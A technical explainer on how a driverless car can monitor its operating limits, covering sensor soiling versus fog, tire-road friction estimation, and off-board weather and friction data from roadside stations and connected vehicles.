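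It is better to compare two sensors of the same kind that face the same way. Fog should affect two forward cameras about equally, while a splash of mud may hit only one. Cameras facing different directions are less useful, because a low sun can blind the front camera and leave the rear one unaffected.

### Washing as an experiment

The most direct test is to clean the sensor and compare its data from before and after. When Kang and colleagues cleaned and dried their plate, radar transmission through it returned to roughly the original level. If washing restores a camera's contrast, the lens was probably dirty. If the contrast doesn't change, the cause may be fog, a damaged lens or dirt that the washer couldn't remove.

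But if the car drives out of a fog bank during the wash, the wash will appear to have worked. The car can avoid this mistake by washing only one of two forward cameras and using the other as a control. If both images improve, the fog has thinned, but if only the washed camera's image improves, its lens was dirty. Washing one camera at a time also keeps the other usable during the wash.

In *SoilingNet*, Uřičář, Křížek and colleagues (2019) describe a washing system that sprays warm water from a tank. They want few false alarms because someone has to refill the tank. Some systems add an air blower to remove the remaining water, which could otherwise look like more soiling.

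### A case with two explanations

Suppose the front camera loses contrast on a damp morning, and fog is four times as likely as dirt to be the cause, so the odds of dirt to fog are 1 to 4. Each observation e multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, P(e | dirt) / P(e | fog). The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and a developer would have to measure them.

| Observation | Probability if dirt | Probability if fog | Ratio | Odds of dirt to fog |
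|---|---|---|---|---|
| A blurred edge stays on the same pixels for 5 s | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8 | 2 to 1 |
| Lidar still receives its usual distant echoes | 0.90 | 0.15 | 6 | 12 to 1 |
| Contrast returns after a wash, but not in the unwashed camera | 0.80 | 0.05 | 16 | 192 to 1 |

The probability of dirt rises from 20 percent to 67, then 92 and finally 99.5 percent. If the wash had changed nothing, the last ratio would have been 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, and the odds of dirt would have fallen from 12:1 to about 2.5:1. Dirt would still have been the better explanation, so the car could reasonably wash the sensor again or try heat.

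Multiplying the ratios assumes that the observations are independent given the cause. Two similar tests on the same camera image are not independent, so counting both would make the car too confident. The calculation also ignores the possibility that dirt and fog are both present. In that case, washing the lens would improve the image at all distances, but distant objects would stay faint. The car might travel 200 m at full speed while it collects five seconds of images and washes the lens, so it should slow down first.

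### Learned detectors

Much of the camera research goes back to the car parts supplier Valeo. For *SoilingNet*, Uřičář and colleagues labeled 76,448 images from cameras around the car, marking soiled areas as opaque or transparent. Their network shared its early layers with object detection, which saves computation but means a single cause can make both fail. It classified tiles of 64 by 64 pixels and, depending on the camera, found 98.9 to 99.9 percent of the soiled ones, but only 59 to 71 percent of its alarms were correct. It often mistook motion blur, which is common at high speed, for transparent soiling.

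When judging whole images, a detector trained with the best of several methods found 58 percent of soiling, with a false alarm rate of 14 percent. About 52 percent of the test images showed soiling, far more than a car would normally encounter. If a lens were dirty 2 percent of the time, only about 8 percent of such a detector's alarms would be correct. If the car checked the lens once a minute and used 50 mL per wash, false alarms alone would empty a 5-liter tank in about 12 hours. Waiting for several alarms in a row would reduce false alarms, but less so for those caused by motion blur, which can last as long as the car drives fast.

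*TiledSoilingNet* (Das, Křížek and colleagues, 2020) estimated the share of each tile covered by each type of soiling, since one tile often contains several types. Valeo also released 5,000 soiling images in its public WoodScape dataset, which let others test their own methods.

*Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (Beránek, Diviš and Gruber, 2025) used this public set to train networks that label every pixel. The best network in its main comparison labelled 94.0 percent of pixels correctly. The published figure for the older tile method is 87.4 percent, but it came from the full private dataset, so the two are not directly comparable. Larger versions of the new network performed about the same.

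WoodScape contains runs of seven or eight consecutive frames, and the original split put frames from the same run into both the training and test sets. A network could therefore score well by recognizing a smear it had already seen. Beránek and colleagues made a new split that keeps each run together. They also found 685 images with plainly wrong labels and about 1,375 with inconsistent classes. They cleaned the training labels but not the test labels, so the 94.0 percent partly measures agreement with labels that may be wrong.

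James and colleagues had encountered a similar problem with lidar. An early network separated a clean cover from a dirty one with 100 percent accuracy when training and test data came from the same layer of dirt. After they cleaned the sensor and applied new dirt, accuracy fell to 80 percent. Their final network combined a front view and a top view of the near-range returns. On newly applied contamination, it distinguished clean, dirt, salt and frost with 99.2 percent accuracy. Adding a second type of dirt reduced this to 78.0 percent, but confusing two types of dirt matters little if the car washes off both. *LiDAR Contamination Recognition Based on Optimized PointNet* (Wei, Quo and colleagues, 2025) reported over 99 percent accuracy at separating clean, muddy and leaf-covered lidars on city roads.

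Jati and colleagues tested whether a detector of lidar contamination works in a place it wasn't trained on. They used 78,000 frames with water, mud, dust, salt water, lubricant or foam on the lidar's cover, recorded in a tunnel and at two distances in an outdoor parking area. Their network, which has only 259 parameters, groups the points into half-meter cubes, links neighboring cubes and learns which links matter. They trained it on one of the three settings and tested it on another, in all six combinations.

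The network's F1 score, which combines the share of contamination found with the share of alarms that were correct, ranged from 0.82 to 0.95. A simpler classifier using 28 summary statistics scored from 0.17 to 0.86. Discarding the frames that the network flagged removed at least 97 percent of an object detector's high-confidence errors. Preparing and classifying a frame took about 0.2 seconds, in which time a vehicle moving at 20 m/s travels 4 m.

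These results show that networks can recognize dirt, but they are little evidence that networks can distinguish dirt from fog. The network of Jati and colleagues classifies its input as "clean" or "contaminated", and WoodScape's labels describe how much soiling obscures the image. A detector could score well on either dataset and still trigger sensor cleaning whenever there is fog. To check for this, a developer would have to test the detector with clean and dirty sensors, each in clear air and in fog.

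Radar blockage has received less attention, and Kang and colleagues measured the physics of blockage, not the performance of a learned detector. Possenti and colleagues have released software that could help fill the gap by adding simulated faults to real recordings. It has 94 routines: 41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar. Simulated cracks and deposits keep their pattern over many frames, while passing disturbances change from frame to frame. Each frame is labeled with the fault and its severity. However, nobody has calibrated the severity levels against real degraded sensors, so a detector that does well on the simulated faults still needs testing with real mud and fog.

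### Snow, spray and ice

Snow can fall in front of a sensor and stick to it at the same time, so the sensor may be dirty and the weather bad at once. In the recordings for *RADIATE* (2020), a radar dataset, heavy snow could block the sensors within three minutes, or 3.6 km at 20 m/s. The car can measure the two effects separately by cleaning the sensor repeatedly. The image just after cleaning shows the effect of the falling snow, and the decline over the next few minutes shows how fast snow is sticking. A developer could set a limit on each, and have the car stop if the sensor cover needs cleaning every minute, even if the view is good after each cleaning.

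Spray from a truck also affects both the air and the lens. The car can drop back to tell which is blurring the image. If the image improves as the gap grows, the spray was in the air, but blur that remains after the truck has turned off the road is probably from water on the lens. Radar may help less than it seems, because *Systematic Categorization of Influencing Factors on Radar-Based Perception* notes that spray can cause false detections, although one experiment found that most droplets were too small to return an echo. Voxel51's *SemanticSpray++* has 36 labeled scenes of camera, lidar and radar data recorded in spray at various speeds and distances. The vehicle ahead is a car or a van, so the scenes do not cover the larger cloud behind a truck.

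Comparing sensors fails when ice covers them all, because the effects resemble those of fog. Both forward cameras lose contrast, the lidar loses its distant echoes, and the radar may keep working if the ice is dry. In the worked case, the lidar observation would then have a likelihood ratio close to 1 and barely change the odds. The car can still check its thermometer and the echoes from its own lidar cover. It can also use its heaters, warming one camera first and leaving the other as a control.

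If the heaters cannot keep up with the ice, some sensors may still work at close range. *Perception and Sensing for Autonomous Vehicles Under Adverse Weather Conditions* (2021) describes a safety scanner that can still detect nearby objects with sawdust stuck to its window. Detecting only nearby objects might let a car creep off the road, but it is not enough for driving at 20 m/s. The car therefore has to start slowing before ice reduces its recognition distance to the 70 m it needs to stop, even if it cannot tell the ice from fog.

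## Tire grip, which is measurable mainly when it is used

A clean camera in clear air can show that visibility is well above 150 m. The example car's other condition is enough grip to brake at 4 m/s². The camera shows much less about this because grip depends on the contact between the tires and the road.

A tire produces a braking or driving force only when it slips a little. For braking, slip is the relative difference between the car's speed and the speed of the tread:

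s = (v − Rω) / (Rω),

where v is the car's speed, R the tire's rolling radius and ω the rate at which the wheel turns. If the car travels at 20 m/s while the tread moves at 19.8 m/s, the slip is about 0.01, or 1 percent.

The normalized force f is the tire's force divided by the load on it. As slip increases from zero, f rises steeply, then levels off at the peak friction coefficient m. Braking at 4 m/s² requires an m of at least 4/9.81, or about 0.41, and slightly more if the four tires do not reach their limits together.

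### Why gentle driving reveals little

The brush model treats the tread as a row of elastic bristles. As Albinsson (2018), in *Online and Offline Identification of Tyre Model Parameters*, explains, each bristle bends after it touches the road, and starts to slide once the bending force exceeds the friction available at that point. If the pressure under the tire has a parabolic shape, the normalized force is

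f = Cs − C²s²/(3m) + C³s³/(27m²), for s up to 3m/C.

Beyond that slip, every bristle slides and f = m. The normalized stiffness C is the slope of the curve at zero slip and, in this model, depends only on the tire. The road's grip m appears only in the second and third terms, which account for the sliding bristles.

For a tire with normalized stiffness C = 20, at a slip of 0.001, roughly what a car needs to hold a steady speed, the normalized force f is 0.01985 on a road with friction coefficient m = 0.9 and 0.01956 on one with m = 0.3. The difference is only 1.5 percent. To produce the same force on the slippery road at 20 m/s, the tread would have to slip about 0.3 mm/s faster. At a slip of 0.01, the forces are 0.186 and 0.159, a difference of about 15 percent.

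Even a 15 percent difference in force is not enough to tell the two roads apart if the tire's stiffness is uncertain. At a slip of 0.01, a softer tire with C = 17 produces almost the same force on the good road as the original tire does on the slippery one. The next table compares dry asphalt with a road that only just meets the example car's limit, again with C = 20.

| Braking | Normalized force | Slip if m = 0.9 | Slip if m = 0.41 | Increase in slip |
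|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s² | 0.10 | 0.53% | 0.56% | 5% |
| 2 m/s² | 0.20 | 1.11% | 1.26% | 14% |
| 3 m/s² | 0.31 | 1.74% | 2.25% | 29% |
| 4 m/s² | 0.41 | 2.46% | 5.07% | 106% |

In *Design of Tyre Force Excitation for Tyre-Road Friction Estimation*, Albinsson, Bruzelius and colleagues (2016) tested how much of its available grip a tire must use before an estimator can find the friction coefficient. They added realistic noise to force curves measured for six combinations of tire and surface, on wet asphalt and gravel. To keep the average error in the coefficient below 0.1, the brush model needed data up to 75 percent of the available grip, and three other tire models needed 60 to 67.5 percent. They write that no one should expect an estimate below 30 percent.

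On a road with a friction coefficient of 0.9, using 75 percent of the grip means braking at 6.6 m/s², which is close to an emergency stop. On a road with a coefficient of 0.41, it means braking at 3 m/s². An estimator therefore needs less braking to recognize a slippery road than to measure the grip of a good one. *Quantification of Excitation Required for Accurate Friction Estimation* (2016) puts the share of grip needed for an accurate estimate at 54 to 94 percent for the brush model, depending on the tire and the surface. Once a vehicle is braking hard, the estimate can be fast. In a simulated stop, the estimator detected a sudden drop in friction and settled on the new value within 0.06 seconds.

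With too little braking, an estimate of tire grip can be too high or too low. *Bayesian Optimization-based Tire Parameter and Uncertainty Estimation for Real-World Data* (2025) fitted a tire curve to simulated data with slip up to 2 percent, and the curve greatly overshot the true peak. Albinsson and colleagues found that noise in the slip signal can make a good road resemble a slippery one. A developer therefore cannot assume that a poor estimate will be cautious.

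### The dispute over slip slope

Gustafsson (1996), in *Slip-Based Tire-Road Friction Estimation*, tried to estimate peak friction without hard braking. The idea was that the slope of the friction-slip curve at low slip differs between surfaces, so a car could infer the peak from normal driving. Gustafsson acknowledged that this contradicts classical tire theory, in which the slope depends only on the tire.

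The method compares the speeds of the driven and free-rolling wheels and fits the line

s = f/k + δ,

where s is now the slip of the driven wheels, k is the slip slope, the measured counterpart of C, and δ is an offset caused by small differences in tire radius. A pressure change of more than 0.2 bar in any tire shifts δ by about 0.001, as much as the entire slip at a steady speed. To separate k from δ, the force has to vary, so the driver must keep changing the throttle. In one drive with too little variation, the estimate of k was 148 instead of 84.

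Gustafsson's system ran for more than 15,000 km in a Volvo 850. With one winter tire, a threshold of k = 30 clearly separated asphalt from snow and ice. When the car drove from asphalt onto gravel, a change detector raised an alarm after 0.6 seconds. The system also correctly warned of invisible ice on a highway, where m was about 0.4, just below the example car's limit. That is encouraging, but all the ice drives with that tire came from one occasion.

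The threshold did not work for other tires. One tire needed a threshold of about 47, and a nearly worn-out tire gave higher slopes throughout. Losing 0.5 bar of pressure in a driven wheel lowered the slope k by 20 percent, and repeated tests under the same conditions agreed only to within about 10 percent. The classifier was also unavailable during braking, in sharp bends and for the first 10 km of a drive, while the tires and engine warmed up. Gustafsson proposed that the car recalibrate itself whenever the road seems to be smooth asphalt, but a car that mistook smooth ice for asphalt would then treat ice as normal.

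Later evidence suggests that slip slope responds mainly to soft material on the road. Fichtinger (2024), in *Pneumatic tire aquaplaning detection using effect-based methods*, explains that snow or gravel gives way under the tread and acts like a second spring in series with the bristles, which lowers the slope. Ice with a dry surface and roads with a thin film of water have no such layer, and the slope there barely changes or rises slightly.

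*Road Friction Virtual Sensing*, by Acosta, Kanarachos and Blundell, describes a more direct test, in which Andrieux and colleagues braked on five hard pavements with summer and winter tires, new and worn, in 40 combinations. Peak friction varied almost threefold between the pavements, but Andrieux and colleagues could not distinguish them by slope. Worn tires were stiffer than new ones, which raises the slope. Since worn tread usually grips less on a wet road, an estimator that took a higher slope to mean more grip would err on the dangerous side by overestimating the grip of worn tires.

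The method can still help a car recognize snow, but its value for black ice is doubtful because a thin, hard film adds almost no softness. *Maximum Tire-Road Friction Coefficient Estimation* reports that the effect is very small, and that estimating peak friction from the slope requires prior knowledge, such as a look-up table for the tire.

Standing water is a more promising case because it can be detected without braking, although only once the car is already in it. At speed, water pushes up the front of the tire's contact area, which increases rolling resistance and can abruptly slow a free-rolling wheel. When Fichtinger's test car drove into a watered lane, the detector registered this slowing within half a second and a drop in slip slope after about 1.5 seconds.

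### Machine learning on wheel signals

A neural network can use more than the slope. In *Binary Road Surface Classification Using Machine Learning on Production Vehicle Signals*, Hariharan, Basiri and Singh (2026) used about 20 hours of driving on dry or damp roads and 10 hours on snow or ice, mostly at gentle accelerations. Their first classifier, a set of decision trees, used four features of a four-second recording, such as the slip and how quickly it changed. The second, a neural network, used two seconds of wheel speeds, torques, accelerations and steering.

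| Classifier | Dry or damp windows recognized | Snow or ice windows recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | 98% | 92% |
| Neural network | 98.9% | 89.0% |

These figures are probably too favorable, because Hariharan and colleagues divided overlapping windows at random between training and testing. A new window began every 0.1 seconds, so a four-second test window could share 97.5 percent of its data with a training window. The researchers acknowledge this possible leak, and they judged performance on separate drives only by inspection. All the data came from one model of electric car on winter tires.

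The task was also easier than the example car's. The team left out wet roads, slush and changes of surface, and did not report results for ice and snow separately. An optical sensor supplied the labels, so the figures measure agreement with it about the type of surface, not whether m was above 0.41. Smoothing the output delays detection by about 3 seconds, or 60 m at 20 m/s. A classifier that recognizes most snow without braking would still be a useful early warning.

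### Cornering and steering torque

Cornering also loads the tires. The sideways force on a slipping tire acts slightly behind the center of the contact area, which produces a torque that tends to straighten the steered wheel. The tread at the back of the contact area slides first, which moves the force forward and weakens this self-aligning torque well before the sideways force peaks.

In the brush model, as sideways slip increases, the tire's aligning torque departs from a straight line earlier than its sideways force does. Let x = Cs/(3m), where s is the sideways slip, m is the friction coefficient and C is the cornering stiffness divided by the load on the tire. The force is proportional to 1 − (1 − x)³ and the torque to x(1 − x)³. The torque peaks at x = 1/4, when the tire is using 58 percent of its grip. At a cornering acceleration of 1 m/s² and with C = 20, the torque is 11 percent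 below a straight-line extrapolation from small slip if m = 0.9 and 25 percent below it if m = 0.41. The force is only 4 and 9 percent below its own extrapolation in the same two cases.

In practice, the car still has to corner fairly hard to get an accurate estimate. Acosta and colleagues cite a project that needed about 0.3 g of sideways acceleration. At 20 m/s, that means a curve with a radius of about 136 m, much tighter than those on most motorways. Power steering can provide a torque signal, but there is almost no torque to measure on a straight road, and Fichtinger warns that errors in measuring and modeling the torque can easily distort the estimate.

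### Testing the road on purpose

A car can create the force needed to measure grip by driving the front wheels and braking the rear ones at the same time. The two forces nearly cancel, so the tires produce large forces while the car keeps its speed. Albinsson tried this in a real car with a combustion engine, raising the force to about 7,000 N over 2 seconds. On smooth roads the ride felt normal, but the engine was louder and the brakes were audible.

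On wet basalt, a very slippery test surface, the rear wheels locked repeatedly even when the car was driving straight. Locked rear wheels can make a car spin, because a sliding tire has little grip to resist sideways forces. Limiting the slip would prevent this, but the right limit depends on the tire and the road, which the test is supposed to identify. Albinsson later simulated a controller that searches for the limit gradually. The controller still needed trials in a real vehicle, and questions about tire wear and passenger comfort remained largely unresolved.

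The test also uses energy. Albinsson's formula multiplies half the peak force by the speed and the duration. At 50 km/h this gives about 97 kJ, although the figure in the thesis is 10 kJ, apparently because of an arithmetic error. If a car did the same test every 200 m at 20 m/s, the average extra load would be 700 N, about twice the force an 1,800 kg car needs to hold that speed. An electric car could recover some of the energy by braking with a motor.

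The example car could use less force because its test only has to show whether m is at least 0.41. If the car's 1,800 kg is spread evenly over both axles, about 3,600 N at each axle would be enough, which Albinsson's car could have reached in one second. On ice with m = 0.1, the tires would reach their limit after a quarter of a second, and the controller would have to remove the force immediately.

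Fichtinger uses much smaller forces. In simulation, the front and rear axles pushed against each other with 250 N, in patterns smooth enough that passengers should not notice. When the slip slope fell to a third of its normal value, the estimator detected the change after a little over 2 seconds. Sudden steps in force cut this to about 1 second, but passengers can feel the steps, which may also exceed the available grip. Because the method measures slip slope, it shares the weakness of slip-slope estimation on dry ice.

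### Looking at the road ahead

All these methods measure the road under the tires, but the car needs an estimate of the grip 70 m ahead. Cameras can classify the surface at a distance as dry, wet, snowy or icy. They detect causes of low grip, such as snow or water, so the car must infer how much grip its own tires will have on that surface.

Surface type only loosely predicts peak friction. Albinsson and colleagues point out that peak friction can differ for the same tire on two surfaces of the same class, and for two tires on the same surface. In Gustafsson's braking tests with the winter tire, m was about 0.3 on snow and 0.35 on ice, so the ice had slightly more grip. With another tire, m reached only 0.41 on a salted road that Gustafsson had labeled asphalt. Even if a classifier had correctly identified that road as asphalt, the car would still have been exactly at its limit.

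Black ice is harder to classify because the dark road shows through it, and harder still at a distance. With the camera geometry used earlier for fog, a 5 m patch that begins 70 m ahead covers fewer than three rows of pixels. At 20 m, it covers 30 rows, but the car can no longer stop before reaching it.

Infrared surface sensors can help distinguish water from ice, even when both look black, because the two absorb different wavelengths. These sensors usually point at a spot close to the vehicle, so they give little warning. Gustafsson noted that an optical sensor at the front of a car is also difficult to keep clean. Microphones can pick up the change in tire noise on a wet road, and Gustafsson considered them promising for detecting the risk of aquaplaning, but they respond only to the road the tires are already on. None of these sensors measures the condition of the car's tires, so an image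 of a wet road could lead to the same grip estimate for new and worn tread.

*Vision-Augmented On-Track System Identification for Autonomous Racing via Attention-Based Priors* (2026) uses the camera's probabilities for each surface type to calculate an expected friction value, which the tire-based estimator takes as its starting point. This suits a racing car, which loses time if it underestimates grip and can slide out of control if it overestimates it.

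An expected value is less suitable for an ODD monitor. Suppose a camera assigns a 70 percent probability to dry asphalt (friction coefficient 0.9), 20 percent to wet asphalt (0.6) and 10 percent to ice (0.1). The expected friction coefficient is 0.76, far above the limit, but there is a 10 percent chance that the car cannot brake at even 1 m/s².

### A safe lower bound

The monitor needs only a lower bound on m, a value that the true grip very probably exceeds. If the car brakes at 4.5 m/s² without its tires sliding, the road has supplied at least that much grip. This inference requires no tire model, although the developer must allow for measurement error.

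Suppose the error in measured braking has a standard deviation of 0.2 m/s². For 95 percent confidence, the monitor subtracts 0.33 m/s² before dividing by 9.81.

| What the car does | What this shows about m | Is m at least 0.41? |
|---|---|---|
| Holds a steady speed | Almost nothing | Unknown |
| Brakes at 2 m/s² without sliding | At least 0.17 | Unknown |
| Brakes at 4.5 m/s² without sliding | At least 0.42 | Yes, on that stretch |
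| Slides while braking at 2 m/s² | Between 0.17 and 0.24 | No |

A car can behave very differently on two roads that satisfy the same average bound. If the left wheels are on ice with m = 0.1 and the right wheels are on asphalt with m = 0.9, the average is 0.5, but hard braking would pull the car to the right. The monitor should therefore calculate a bound for each wheel where it can.

Cautious driving provides little information about tire grip. According to Gustafsson, normalized force stays below 0.2 in normal driving. A driver who never exceeds that value will notice ice with m = 0.1, because the tires slide, but cannot distinguish a road with m = 0.3 from one with m = 0.9. A driverless car programmed for a smooth ride has the same problem, and it may drive even more gently when it suspects ice.

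*Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (2025) estimates the friction coefficient m as the highest normalized force so far without slip. A racing car often approaches its grip limit, so this maximum can come close to the true value. A car that never brakes harder than 2 m/s² would get an estimate of about 0.2, and a monitor that required 0.41 would not let it drive even on dry asphalt. The maximum also becomes unsafe when the surface changes, because an estimate from a hard stop on dry asphalt would be too high for ice a kilometer later.

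Albinsson and colleagues observe that assuming the worst about grip makes a car so slow that passengers and other drivers may not accept it. Assuming good grip until the tires slide has the opposite fault. Hariharan and colleagues note that current automatic emergency braking assumes dry-road friction to avoid false alarms. For the example car, that assumption would remove the grip check altogether.

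*Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories* (Ojala, 2026) describes a method for estimating friction along a recorded drive. The method keeps only the points where the tires slipped enough to reveal their grip limit, then fits a curve of friction along the route. The curve's uncertainty generally grows with distance from those points. In simulation, the method was more accurate than common methods that run during the drive.

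A monitor based on such a curve should compare the lower bound of the friction estimate with 0.41. If the curve gives 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95 percent lower bound is 0.45, which is enough. With a standard deviation of 0.20, the bound falls to 0.37, which is too low. Ojala's method would need one change for this purpose, because it keeps the highest friction values in each short stretch of road and could miss a few meters of ice between stretches of good asphalt.

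The example car could get a bound on grip during the drive by making some of its ordinary stops at 4.5 m/s² instead of 2 m/s², when it has no passengers and nobody is close behind. This would have few drawbacks and would detect widespread ice or snow early in a trip.

Suppose that on a bad night isolated slippery patches begin at random, on average once every 5 km. The probability that one begins within the next d meters is 1 − e^(−d/5,000), or 1.4 percent over the 70 m the car needs to stop. This probability is the same immediately after a perfect braking test, so testing more often would not lower it.

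## Weather services, roadside sensors and other vehicles as a second source

Off-board information, meaning data about conditions from sources outside the vehicle, can cover road that the car's own sensors have not reached. A car that drove the same road ten minutes earlier may have slid on ice that the example car cannot detect in advance. If the earlier car's report arrives in time, the example car can slow down before it reaches the ice.

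Off-board information can also reduce common-cause failures. A roadside visibility meter, which is designed to work in fog, shines light into the air and measures how much of it the droplets scatter. The meter has its own lens and electronics and does not use the car's neural networks, so mud on the car or a gap in the car's training data cannot affect it.

Kulmala, Kotilainen and colleagues (2022), in *Information exchange between traffic management centres and automated vehicles*, propose that ODD monitoring rely partly on external sources such as roadside weather stations. In their example, an ADS approaching a fog bank cannot tell how badly the fog impairs visibility. A roadside weather station sends it a visibility measurement, which the ADS compares with its ODD.

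*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) finds that neither the driving software under research nor the systems in service include vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication, the exchange of messages with other vehicles and roadside equipment. Operators do use weather data to decide when to send cars out. Waymo, for example, paused its Bay Area service because of a forecast. In *Robotaxis must improve sensor infrastructure to weather climate risk*, Leggett (2026) describes extreme weather as a material risk for robotaxi companies.

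### What each channel supplies

The table gives rough figures for existing systems.

| Channel | Quantity supplied | Spacing or resolution | Delay | Responsible for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | Chance of fog, rain, snow or ice | 1 to 10 km | Issued hours ahead | Weather service |
| Weather radar | Rain and snow above the road | About 1 km | 5 to 10 minutes | Weather service |
| Road weather station | Visibility, precipitation, wind, road surface | One point, often tens of kilometers from the next | About 10 minutes | Road authority |
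| Roadside camera and lidar | Positions of road users | Under 1 m, within about 200 m | About 0.1 s | Owner of the equipment |
| Other cars | Grip, hazards | Tens of meters, where connected cars drive | Seconds to an hour | Carmaker or data supplier |
| Remote operator | Judgment of the car's images | The car's own cameras | Up to several seconds | Operator of the fleet |

Weather radar can warn the example car of rain but not of fog, because the beam usually passes hundreds of meters above the road and fog droplets are too small to return a useful echo. Xweather, a commercial weather service, offers carmakers probabilities of water, snow and ice on the road, updated every 15 minutes and predicted two hours ahead.

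*Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety in Cold Climates* investigates a road weather model that could prevent unnecessary ODD exits in winter. It examines whether the car's air thermometer can indicate road surface temperature. A good estimate would let an operator run vehicles on some cold but ice-free mornings that a simple air temperature limit rules out. However, faults in the car's thermometer would also affect any model that relies on it.

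Road weather stations measure conditions directly, but they are sparse. DATEX II's *Digital Winter* (2023) lists 790 of them for 100,000 km of Swedish road, or one per 127 km. If they were evenly spaced, a 500 m fog bank at a random place would have a 0.4 percent chance of covering a station. Road authorities improve these odds by placing stations in valleys that collect fog and on bridges that freeze early. Even so, a Norwegian maintenance contractor said in *Evaluation Outcome Report* (Seter and Arnesen, 2017) that a station does not necessarily represent nearby places, particularly on mountain passes.

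Kulmala and colleagues report that road operators typically take about ten minutes to register an event and locate it only to within 0.5 to 10 km. They recommend stricter targets for around 2035, when they expect enough connected vehicles to supply the data. For bad weather, an operator should register a change within 5 minutes and locate it to within 100 m. At least 90 percent of real events should appear in the data, and 92 percent of published events should be correct.

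Even these targets leave large gaps for a moving car. The example car covers 6 km in 5 minutes. If a report places the edge of an icy stretch to within 100 m, the ice may start 100 m before the reported position. The car needs 70 m to stop, so it has to start braking 170 m before that position to be sure of stopping before the ice.

Denser coverage is expensive. A fog detection system in West Virginia cost $1.03 million, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *ITS for Low Visibility* (2024). Agencies tend to install such systems where dense fog recurs and causes unusually many crashes, as the Minnesota Department of Transportation (MnDOT) describes in *Reduced Visibility Warning*. MnDOT also expects to exchange data from these systems with automated vehicles.

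### A fog report from 5 km away

Suppose a station 5 km ahead measured a visibility of 120 m ten minutes ago, which is below the example car's limit. The fog bank is 500 m wide and drifts at 3 m/s, so it has moved 1.8 km since the reading and no longer covers the station. If it is drifting along the road toward the car, the car will reach it in a little over two minutes. If it is drifting across the road, the car may miss it completely.

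A weather station's report of fog raises the chance of fog even at places too far away to be in the same fog bank, because it shows that fog formed that morning. Suppose fog banks form on one morning in ten and then cover 20 percent of the road. The chance of fog at a given place is 2 percent without any report, and a report of fog raises it to 20 percent at these distant places.

A clear reading lowers the chance of patchy fog only from 2 to 1.6 percent, because even on a foggy morning the station is between fog banks 80 percent of the time. A single station is therefore much better at warning of patchy fog than at ruling it out.

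After a report of fog, the car is probably still in clear air at any given moment, but it will probably meet fog soon. Banks of this size that cover a fifth of the road begin about every 2.5 km. If they begin at random, there is about an 86 percent chance that at least one begins within the next 5 km. The car can use these probabilities as a starting point, but only its own sensors can show where the next bank begins.

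### Friction reports from other cars

A car gets little information about grip from gentle braking, but it may be able to use data from another car that braked hard on the same road. *Road Friction Estimation for Connected Vehicles using Supervised Machine Learning* (2017) describes a Volvo service that sends such data to the cloud and warns nearby cars of slippery roads.

Seter and Arnesen tested Volvo's friction estimates on public roads in Norway. In December 2015 the road authority drove five Volvos and two reference vehicles that measure friction by braking a trailing wheel. The researchers divided the roads into 10 m stretches and kept only the Volvo estimates rated high quality. Each row of the table shows how those estimates were distributed for one range of reference friction.

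| Reference friction | Volvo below 0.25 | Volvo 0.25 to 0.35 | Volvo above 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.25 | 45% | 40% | 15% |
| 0.25 to 0.35 | 54% | 30% | 16% |
| Above 0.35 | 50% | 20% | 30% |

Friction estimates below 0.25 from the Volvos were slightly more common on the roads with the most grip than on those with the least, so they were not evidence of ice. Estimates above 0.35 were somewhat more useful, since they were twice as common on the roads with the most grip as on those with the least. The Volvos' estimates were mostly too low, even though the reference drivers aimed their measuring wheel at the most slippery part of the lane, which would lower the reference values. On many straight stretches, where nobody braked or accelerated, the Volvos produced no good estimate.

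Sweden's road authority began using data from Volvo and Volkswagen cars nationwide in the 2025 winter season, according to Luleå University of Technology's *New research enables private cars to inform the Swedish Transport Administration* (2026). The cars supply an average of 43 million friction observations a month. Braking that triggers the anti-lock system gives highly reliable information. Other onboard systems detect slipperiness earlier and over a wider area, but with less certainty.

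ETSC's *Sweden uses real-time car data to detect slippy roads* (2025) reports a cost of 7 million kronor (€635,000) a year, less than the single fog system in West Virginia. So far the authority mainly uses the data to check how well its anti-icing works, which doesn't require data as quickly as a moving car does.

NIRA Dynamics, a Volkswagen subsidiary, supplies some of the Swedish data. Its software runs in more than 1.5 million vehicles, according to its product manager Petersson. The company also provided and analyzed the data for a trial across 19 US states in the winter of 2023–24, described in the Aurora Program's *Real User Friction for Winter Maintenance Operation and Evaluation*.

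Each car in the trial reported an upper and a lower limit for friction. For each 23 m section of road, the service combined ten minutes of reports and kept the lowest upper limit and the highest lower limit. A section counted as having high friction if the highest lower limit was above 0.5 and the lowest upper limit was at least 0.61. Both thresholds are higher than the 0.41 that the example car needs.

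The service then colored each longer stretch of road. Red and yellow meant it had found slippery sections. Green meant no slipperiness, but it required high friction in only a little over 3 percent of sections. On 20 km of road, that is 27 of about 875 sections, or roughly 600 m of measured road. This may be enough to help an official lift a speed restriction, but it does not show that the next 70 m is free of ice.

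In Parleys Canyon, Utah, the signal showed slippery conditions several hours before officials imposed speed restrictions. That is promising, but the restrictions are only officials' decisions about the weather, so comparing the signal with them cannot give the signal's error rate.

Useful readings are also rarer than the millions of observations suggest. Suppose 1,200 vehicles an hour use a road and 2 percent of them, or 24, are connected. If 1 percent of the connected vehicles brake hard enough on a given section to show that its grip is adequate, that section gets one such reading about every four hours.

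Curves can provide more friction estimates because every passing car has to load its tires there. *Learning to cooperatively estimate road surface friction* (2023) describes a roadside unit that combines data from cars in a bend. In simulation, the worst error was below 10 percent. If the error were the same on real roads, an estimate of about 0.45 would be enough to show that friction is at least 0.41.

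Dedicated sensors can be wrong too. In a test in Bodø, Norway, published by the international road weather commission SIRWEC (2024), the reference friction was 0.30. Two optical sensors classified the road as snowy and gave 0.31 and 0.36. A third classified it as wet and gave 0.62, which would have placed the example car well inside its ODD. Ojala notes that a shared friction map depends on accurate information from the vehicles that contribute to it.

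### Checking the car's perception from the roadside

Roadside sensors can also show whether the car has missed a road user. In *Connected Vehicle Perception Monitoring*, Castelino, Rothemann and colleagues propose combining the detections of all connected vehicles and roadside units into one picture and comparing each vehicle's detections with it. If several of these sources detect a pedestrian where one car detects nothing, that car's perception has probably failed.

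A monitor outside the car does not share the car's computer or power supply, but it has access only to what the car transmits, which may leave out signs of trouble such as low confidence scores. Castelino and colleagues therefore suggest combining monitors inside and outside the car, but they have not yet measured how well this works.

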